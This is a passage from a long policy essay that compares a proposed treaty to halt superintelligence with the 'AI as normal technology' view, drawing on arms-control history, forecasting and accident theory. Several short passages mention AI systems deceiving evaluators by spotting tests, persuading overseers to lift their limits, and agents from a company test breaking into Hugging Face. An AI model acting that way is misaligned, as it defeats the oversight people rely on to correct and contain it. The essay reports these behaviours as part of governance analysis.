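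The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident that this is enough time to learn how to control a superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, contrasts the halt with plans for the United States to stay ahead of China, which might leave only a couple of months for the same work.

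### What sixteen chips could do

The limit of 16 chips should be low enough that nobody can train a forbidden model outside the registered buildings. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the fastest format that the draft's calculation considers. If a training run achieves half of that speed, the largest unregistered cluster performs

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

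It would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and the forbidden level of 10²⁴ in two years. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, reaching the forbidden level would take four years. Scher and colleagues consider two years long enough to make such a run impractical.

However, the same cluster would pass the lower limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models, and nobody can recall them. A group with half a million dollars could therefore train one of these models past the limit in that time, in a building it had no duty to register. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the allowance to eight chips, but that would only extend the time needed to about five months.

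Many small clusters could also work together. A hundred groups with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if the distance between them didn't slow them down. The draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but it would also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips, but think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

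Better algorithms are the most serious problem. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²³, or 81 days on the unregistered cluster. After four years it would take nine days. The halt therefore depends on stopping research as well as counting chips, and research is much harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

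They also assumed in the draft that existing models could do little to help build a superintelligence. They warn that once models can do much of the research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor how the models are used, which is more invasive than checking for training runs. Models can already do some of this research, so governments that adopted the draft now would probably need the more invasive monitoring from the start.

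### Who would sign, and at what price

A long list of members would be little evidence that such a treaty worked. In a 1996 article, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, has dozens of members, none of which has nuclear weapons. A country with no large data centres would likewise give up almost nothing by signing the halt agreement. The members that matter are the United States, China, and a few countries that make chips and the machines for producing them.

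The United States and China would have to join the treaty together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They acknowledge that the United States would be giving up its lead. It would get China's restraint in return, but that is a good bargain only for a president who already believes that racing is more dangerous than losing the race.

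Other governments would join partly to get chips, since members could sell AI chips only to one another, and this incentive would grow as more supplier countries joined. But those countries would also bear some of the largest costs. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them. Both companies depend on chips improving every few years, but the draft restricts research into better AI chips and lets the council cap production.

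Negotiators often deal with such losses through side payments, in which countries that gain from a treaty compensate those that lose. Scher and colleagues offer members security and access to computing, and suggest that governments pay the owners of chips they seize, but they propose no fund for countries like the Netherlands. Such a fund would, however, reward governments for having something threatening to give up. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, but it later built a bomb.

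The council might deter more countries from joining than the costs would. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty permanently divided the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. If India signed the draft agreement, the United States and China could rewrite it without India's consent. Adding other powers to the council would help, but each new member would also have a veto.

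None of the fifteen articles covers ratification. In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999, three years after the president had signed it. That ban still isn't in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and not all have. A president can avoid the Senate with a less formal deal, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can leave it as easily as Donald Trump did in 2018. Congress would also need to pass laws against research that is now legal. The closest precedent is the government's power to declare privately developed ideas about nuclear weapons secret, and American courts have never settled whether it has that power.

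### Two treaties that restrained states and one that failed

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article, but note that a precedent shows only that states have agreed to something similar, not that the article will work. Treaties with similar ambitions have had very different results.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It began with unusual advantages. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, substitutes were being developed, and an American government analysis found that cuts would be worth their cost to the United States even if no other country made them. The protocol therefore partly fits the claim that states sign what they already intend to do, but many poorer countries had not planned to phase out the chemicals. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett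 argues that they joined because members restricted trade with outsiders and paid developing countries for the cost of switching. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell after the discovery.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required more of its members. Some had never wanted a bomb, but South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards one in the 1970s, and the United States, which protected them, pressed them to stop. It is therefore hard to say how much of the members' restraint was due to the treaty. The treaty did make such pressure easier by providing inspectors and setting a clear limit. It also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, so the most influential states gave up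 little by joining.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create it, then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. Other members could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention mainly had to restrain a country that still wanted them and had little fear of being caught.

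| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could others see a violation? | Yes, in the air | Often, with inspectors and spies | Rarely |
| What did joining bring? | Trade and money | Civilian technology and often protection | Very little |
| How much did states want what they gave up? | Less and less | Some wanted it badly | Moscow wanted it badly |

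The halt agreement has trade rules like those of the Montreal Protocol and a register of chips that borrows from nuclear inspection. Its research ban is closest to the Biological Weapons Convention, because a small team can break either one in an ordinary building. New refrigerants cool food about as well as the ones the Montreal Protocol phased out, but a leader who hopes to dominate a rival would find existing AI models a poor substitute for superintelligence.

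The draft also repeats the convention's problem with vetoes. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Each power would still have its own spies and satellites and all the technical body's data, and a refusal would look suspicious. But a refusal would not prove a violation, since Iraq obstructed inspectors before 2003 and did not have the weapons it was suspected of hiding.

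### Punishing a nuclear power

The draft's response to violations begins with trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, it allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet worm, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. For pressure on a nuclear-armed state, they cite North Korea, where they acknowledge that sanctions failed. The agreement adds little to the threats that China and the United States can already make against each other, because each would sit on the council and could block any finding against itself. As with the veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946, the other country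 could still act alone, but it would face the same fear of nuclear war.

The rules would probably work best against countries that can't retaliate, which gives those countries another reason to hesitate. Any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and a member may attack on "credible evidence" that it judges for itself. The council then reviews whether the attack was justified, but either of its two members could block an unfavourable verdict on its own attack. The legal basis is also doubtful. A treaty can't take away the rights of countries that haven't joined it, and the United Nations Charter, which overrides other treaties, generally forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, but many lawyers would say that a training run is not yet an armed attack.

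### A month's pause, or ten years' delay

Two proposals from 2026 are less demanding than a halt of several decades. William MacAskill's "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", which appeared in January according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, proposes an international conference. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts declares that an intelligence explosion is beginning. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't use the time to steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds.

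MacAskill's plan is much easier to join. If the United States is more than a month ahead, it would keep its lead through the pause, and the pause may make rivals less likely to resort to theft or attack. The pause would also turn a slow acceleration into a definite event that politicians could respond to, and by then they would have better AI to advise them. But the United States would still largely decide the outcome, and a country about to gain enormous power has little reason to keep promises it made in the month before. Governments that don't expect an intelligence explosion might also sign freely because they think they will never have to carry out the agreement. A month is also a short time to negotiate. The American and Soviet governments already agreed on what a missile was, and they still took nine years to finish the 1991 treaty that cut their nuclear arsenals.

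AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies, in full view of the others. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence permanently, but think they can delay it until the world is ready.

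Plan A addresses the commitment problem that defeated the 1946 proposals. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal, either by using kill switches or by attacking data centres placed in third countries. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars.

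The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed rules for mutual destruction but none for settling disputes. When an American regulator in the scenario wants to ban a Chinese discovery that China considers safe, the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a bargain. The essay adds that radar can show whether missiles are on their way, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also use the kill switch for other reasons, such as having an economy that depended less on AI. One of the plan's creators replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the plan is incomplete, but it wouldn't reassure an official whose country has to accept the switch first.

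The group behind Plan A is candid about the odds. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, its members give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening and put the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the chance of lasting thirty years would be

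0.52³ ≈ 14%

This is a rough guide to a different agreement, but a halt of several decades would have to be much more durable than Plan A.

### Whether states already have a duty to act

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that governments can be obliged to regulate AI without a new treaty. It treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, binding on every state. That principle usually holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Human rights law also requires states to protect life actively as well as refrain from killing. Together, the paper argues, these rules require a government to regulate AI if there is a real possibility that it could cause human extinction, even if nobody can prove it.

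Courts have accepted similar arguments. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. But each step is open to dispute. The United States has long denied that precaution is a binding principle, and China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A duty to regulate could also mean anything from a reporting requirement to a ban.

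The larger weakness of the legal argument is that it is hard to enforce. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have an explicit duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, took Britain, India and Pakistan to the International Court of Justice over this duty, and in 2016 the court dismissed the cases without considering their merits. Its cases against the United States and China never got started because neither country had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The legal argument is therefore more useful to a campaigner in a country with strong courts, or to an official who already wants to act, than to anyone trying to compel a superpower.

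### Changing what is possible, and what it would take

Scher and colleagues answer most political objections by arguing that leaders would find the will for a treaty if they understood the risk, and that having a finished draft would then save time. Their plan could also begin with small steps, such as the United States and China promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids.

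History gives this some support. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear had made them willing to agree, but they left out underground tests because a ban on those would have been hard to verify. Fear isn't always enough, however. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't lead to international control of nuclear weapons.

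A warning would also have to come at the right time. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, so the event that frightened leaders into signing would have to be survivable and leave enough time to find the chips. Frightened leaders might also choose something other than a treaty. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A pointed out that the plan omits the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, which could appeal to voters far more than a deal with China.

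Some critics would object to a halt even if it were feasible, because of the powers it would require. Governments would track researchers, restrict what they may publish and decide who may use large numbers of chips. Plan A's monitors would be physically able to see what people ask their AI systems, in an economy that depends on AI for nearly everything. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan would cap computing with guaranteed privacy at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and computing without it at a hundred billion. At those limits, about one millionth of the world's AI computing would be fully private. The group's member replied that the plan would still work with much more privacy. But nothing in the plan would force a government to give up access it already had.

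Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their agreement, but argue that continuing to develop AI would be worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the agreement would create surveillance without preventing anything.

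The agreement would also be hard to end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, such as years of success in making AI systems safe, but the text has no expiry date and any amendment needs both governments' consent. Either government could therefore keep the halt in place because it liked the monitoring or expected to lose the race that followed. Drafters could make the agreement lapse unless both governments renewed it every ten years, but each would then spend the tenth year preparing for the other to refuse.

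## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Halting the development of superintelligence is justified only if AI might soon escape human control and ordinary government couldn't prevent it. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, dispute both conditions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the fullest objection from policy analysis to the catastrophic-risk argument. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades.

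Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI model changes little until someone turns it into a product and organisations come to rely on it. Organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes could have serious consequences, which gives governments time to regulate it in the usual ways. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some harm anyway, so they think governments should prepare society to withstand it instead of restricting who may build AI. They leave out military AI, which they say needs deeper analysis, so they don't address the concerns of a government that fears a rival's army.

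### From a new model to a changed workplace

Researchers invent new methods, such as language models. Companies then build products on them, people and firms adopt the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. AI tools for editing code came after language models. Some people now use such tools to make simple apps, and the last stage would be software tailored to each person.

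Fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours because it could lose games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely let thousands of unreliable cars learn on public roads.

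Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. A tool that the medical software company Epic built to detect sepsis shows why hospitals might be cautious about newer techniques. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already identified.

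Adoption can be slow even where mistakes do little harm. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Ding's research on how unevenly countries spread new technologies.

American firms' use of AI in 2026 fits this account. The share of firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that pace, AI use would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The share of firms also overstates how much work AI does. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they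 used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Adoption has been much faster inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, and its own models made the ratings behind the second, but the rise would be steep even if the figures were far off.

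Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that programmers adopt AI quickly because they can test code and throw it away if it fails. That is fair, but it means slow adoption gives the least protection inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against this, because the agents came from a company's own test and nobody had adopted them.

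### Whether regulators have time

Companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and airlines, and argue that this competition ended once regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

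Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. When a car crashes, people know which company made it, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries are unlikely to compete by neglecting safety, because accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. It says the right comparison is nuclear power, which never had an arms race and which many countries turned against. This argument holds for a badly tested medical device, but not for an AI-designed pathogen or an escaped system, because neither would stop at a border.

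The claim that governments have time is hardest to defend for hacking. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, and seven months later it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest level. Congress last passed comprehensive technology legislation 30 years ago, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. State legislatures are more active, with about 700 AI bills in 2024 and dozens of new laws.

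Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), writing that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their optimism about misuse rests instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. But a hospital that takes years to adopt a new AI tool will probably also take years to replace software that hackers can break into, so the slow adoption that protects its patients from a bad sepsis detector also leaves them exposed to criminals.

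### Capable systems without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they deny that people must therefore lose control of it. They argue that a system becomes dangerous when it gains power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and that people decide how much power to give it. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will become powerful and try to give them the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep them from becoming powerful.

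The methods for controlling AI come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system that books travel can reach a calendar and a payment card but not the company's bank account. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a preset limit, and auditors check it before and during use. Organisations also extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

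One objection is that a clever system might behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can look for it inside a system and use other AI systems to catch it. But frontier systems can already often detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

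Their confidence also depends on two predictions, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, a system could persuade the people who are supposed to limit it to lift those limits. The 2026 study *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. That counts somewhat against the prediction but doesn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests, arguing that people often give to charity willingly and that persuading a guard to open a locked door is much harder.

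### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit who can get powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences for developers, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience is society's ability to take a shock and keep working. To improve it, Narayanan and Kapoor propose funding research on how criminals actually use AI, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and hiring more experts into government. They expect these measures to help no matter what AI turns out to be.

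They would also promote competition and open models. Wide access helps defenders and keeps a few companies from becoming too powerful, but they admit it would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously while preparing to change course. They think a compromise halfway between the two approaches wouldn't work, because measures that guard against one danger can worsen the other.

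Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection to nonproliferation is that it won't last, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and training gets cheaper every year. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that relied on restriction would therefore have to keep tightening it, and would be highly vulnerable when someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

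Restriction also concentrates power in the government, which would decide what people may build and publish, and in the few companies it licenses. If those companies supplied every bank and hospital, a flaw in one model would affect many of them at once, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Windows. Only the companies' employees could study the models closely enough to find such flaws.

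Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences close to where the harm would occur. A request for a model to write a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can detect a fraud sent to thousands of inboxes. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that these programs became standard tools for defence even though anyone could download them.

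A delay of a few months may be more useful than this implies. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, a temporary form of nonproliferation, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such delays can give defenders a head start. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees with advocates of strict controls that terrorists will try to use AI and that one attack could kill millions. But she rejects their conclusion and would use the time before a new ability spreads to prepare for it. Whether that is enough time depends on the threat. A software company can fix a flaw in weeks, but a country can't improve the ventilation of all its schools before a new pathogen arrives.

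Resilience also demands more of government than restriction does. A president can restrict AI companies with an order, but making hospitals and power grids harder to attack requires money from Congress and years of cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is poor at this, and that it has taken no concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency rules. Presenting resilience as a way to compete with other countries, as Jackson (2026) does in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, may make it more attractive to officials.

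### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and so must be able to explain any probability they rely on. An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid using physics and a count of smaller ones. For human extinction from AI, they argue, there are no similar cases and no reliable theory, so the estimates are guesses.

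Guesses about the risk also vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%.

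A good record doesn't show whom to believe about very rare events. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a one-in-a-million event fails to happen, the cautious forecaster's penalty is only

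0.01² = 0.0001

Luck on other questions easily hides a difference that small. If *ε* is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to detect the exaggeration grows with 1 ÷ *ε*⁶. When *ε* is 1%, about a trillion forecasts are needed. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the number is still about 100 million.

How much the disagreement over the risk matters depends on the policy. Assuming the loss of 30 quadrillion dollars from the particle accelerator example, a research programme that reduced the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth would be worth 360 trillion dollars if the risk were 12% and 7.5 trillion if it were 0.25%. Both sums are far more than such a programme would cost, so the disagreement is a weak reason not to fund it. It is a better reason to hesitate over a ban, which might increase the risk.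 But Narayanan and Kapoor reject the whole calculation. They compare it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that forecasts show over time who understands AI progress, and that they complement other tools such as scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, so the dispute is mostly about forecasts of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows why data on past harm can't settle it. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest that extinction is very unlikely, but those deaths involve current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

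A reader of the 2024 essay made the best objection, which is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't justify their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. In their defence, they argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a principle about legitimate government, and no forecast could confirm or refute it. Someone who thinks governments also owe their citizens protection from disputed dangers will place the burden of proof differently.

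### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that neither a brilliant new model nor a disappointing one should change anyone's mind about their view. Their claim is about how technology affects society, and they say it can seem "almost tautological" to people who share it. This focus on society is convenient for them because it protects the view from most of the evidence that AI companies produce.

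The case for treating AI as a normal technology would be weaker if AI clearly beat teams of trained forecasters on elections and wars. It would also be weaker if organisations rushed to use AI for dangerous tasks before regulators could react, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a key thing to watch. If attackers gained more from AI than defenders year after year, that would undermine the case for resilience. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, reports that Narayanan said in an interview he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

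Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote the longest reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Alexander disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it without making its goals safe. He also doubts that people are near the limit at forecasting, since nothing in their evolution rewarded it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people's abilities come more from their tools than their biology, so better AI makes people better too. But they accept that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly improve on its moves. If the same is true of hacking or AI research, their answer fails for the tasks that matter most.

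*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects that AI's effects won't necessarily stay gradual, even if they are gradual at first. It still suggests that the policy conclusions of the normal-technology view may be right, because a country needs strong defences even more if AI is an abnormal technology.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, but might still fail at routine tasks at the end of the decade. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to give AI the right goals, so AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted independent audits and governments able to track what companies are doing, and they did not want any AI system to improve itself without outsiders watching. They agreed that AI would remain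 a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it were deployed in the near future. Their deepest disagreement is therefore about whether such a system is coming soon.

### Normal accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations to catch failures before they spread. The organisational sociologist Charles Perrow used the word "normal" in a less reassuring sense in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and because the operators misread the situation, they reduced the emergency cooling.

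Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody expects or can see at the time. The second is tight coupling, meaning that events follow each other too quickly for people to think. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, since a late lecture disrupts little else. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected serious accidents there even with good staff. He thought no organisation could both let staff on the spot improvise, as complexity requires, and drill them to obey central rules, as tight coupling requires. He wanted governments to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

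A rival group of scholars at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks and constant training. Carriers also combined two forms of authority that Perrow thought incompatible. Officers give orders by rank in quiet periods, but in a crisis authority passes to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

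The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal as his case. The case should have favoured the optimists, since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

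In this case a safety system caused the danger. Sagan also found that organisations learned poorly from near-misses, because officers had careers to protect and could describe a lucky escape as proof that the safeguards worked. Both findings are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Every monitor and circuit breaker they recommend adds another part that can interact with the rest, and two AI systems that check each other may share the same flaw. Resilience also depends on companies reporting failures that embarrass them.

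The navy had decades of practice running aircraft carriers with equipment that changed slowly, and it didn't have to release a new ship before a competitor did. AI companies face that competition and replace their systems within months. They can copy the navy's overlapping checks and reward staff who report mistakes, but they will struggle to train people on a system before replacing it.

Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling, and his followers can always attribute a long record without accidents to luck. It gives some support to each side of the AI debate. Perrow was willing to give up a technology if its accidents could be terrible, which is close to the case for a halt. But in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) he argued for breaking up concentrations of dangerous materials and economic power so that accidents stay small, which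 is close to the case against nonproliferation. His theory is a good reason to expect serious accidents with AI, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. But it can't show that one of them would end humanity, since most of the accidents he studied left survivors who could investigate.

### Learning from mistakes, if there is time

If accidents are inevitable but survivable, governments can improve their rules after each one. *The Stories We Govern By* recommends this on the pragmatist principle that people should judge a policy by its results. Governments would try rules on a small scale, record what goes wrong, compensate victims and revise them. The paper points out that few people harmed by AI receive compensation today, and those who do usually receive it under older laws such as copyright.

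Governments can experiment and still act quickly. South Korea responded to Covid-19 with rapid contact tracing and drive-through testing, and adjusted both as data came in. Governments can also experiment while planning for disasters that haven't happened. The American nuclear regulator changed its rules after Three Mile Island and after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, but it also uses models to estimate the chance of accidents that haven't yet occurred.

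According to the catastrophic-risk argument, revising the rules after an accident doesn't help if the harm allows no second attempt. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists autonomous agents that act without the right goals as one of these "one-way doors". *The Stories We Govern By* replies that most AI failures today are small and visible, but leaves open whether this will continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Those measurements didn't affect the asteroid's course, but the surest way to learn whether a much more capable AI would stay under control is to build one, and people who fear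 that this step would be irreversible want to prevent it.

Researchers can learn something from weaker systems, for instance by training one to deceive and seeing whether another team can detect the deception. Governments could also decide in advance which results would lead them to restrict development. Deciding early matters because, like Sagan's officers, an agency or company that has just survived a near-miss has a strong incentive to call it a success. Such a rule would still fail against a system that gave no warning, so its value depends on how good the tests for deception become.

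## The European Union's rules on systemic risk

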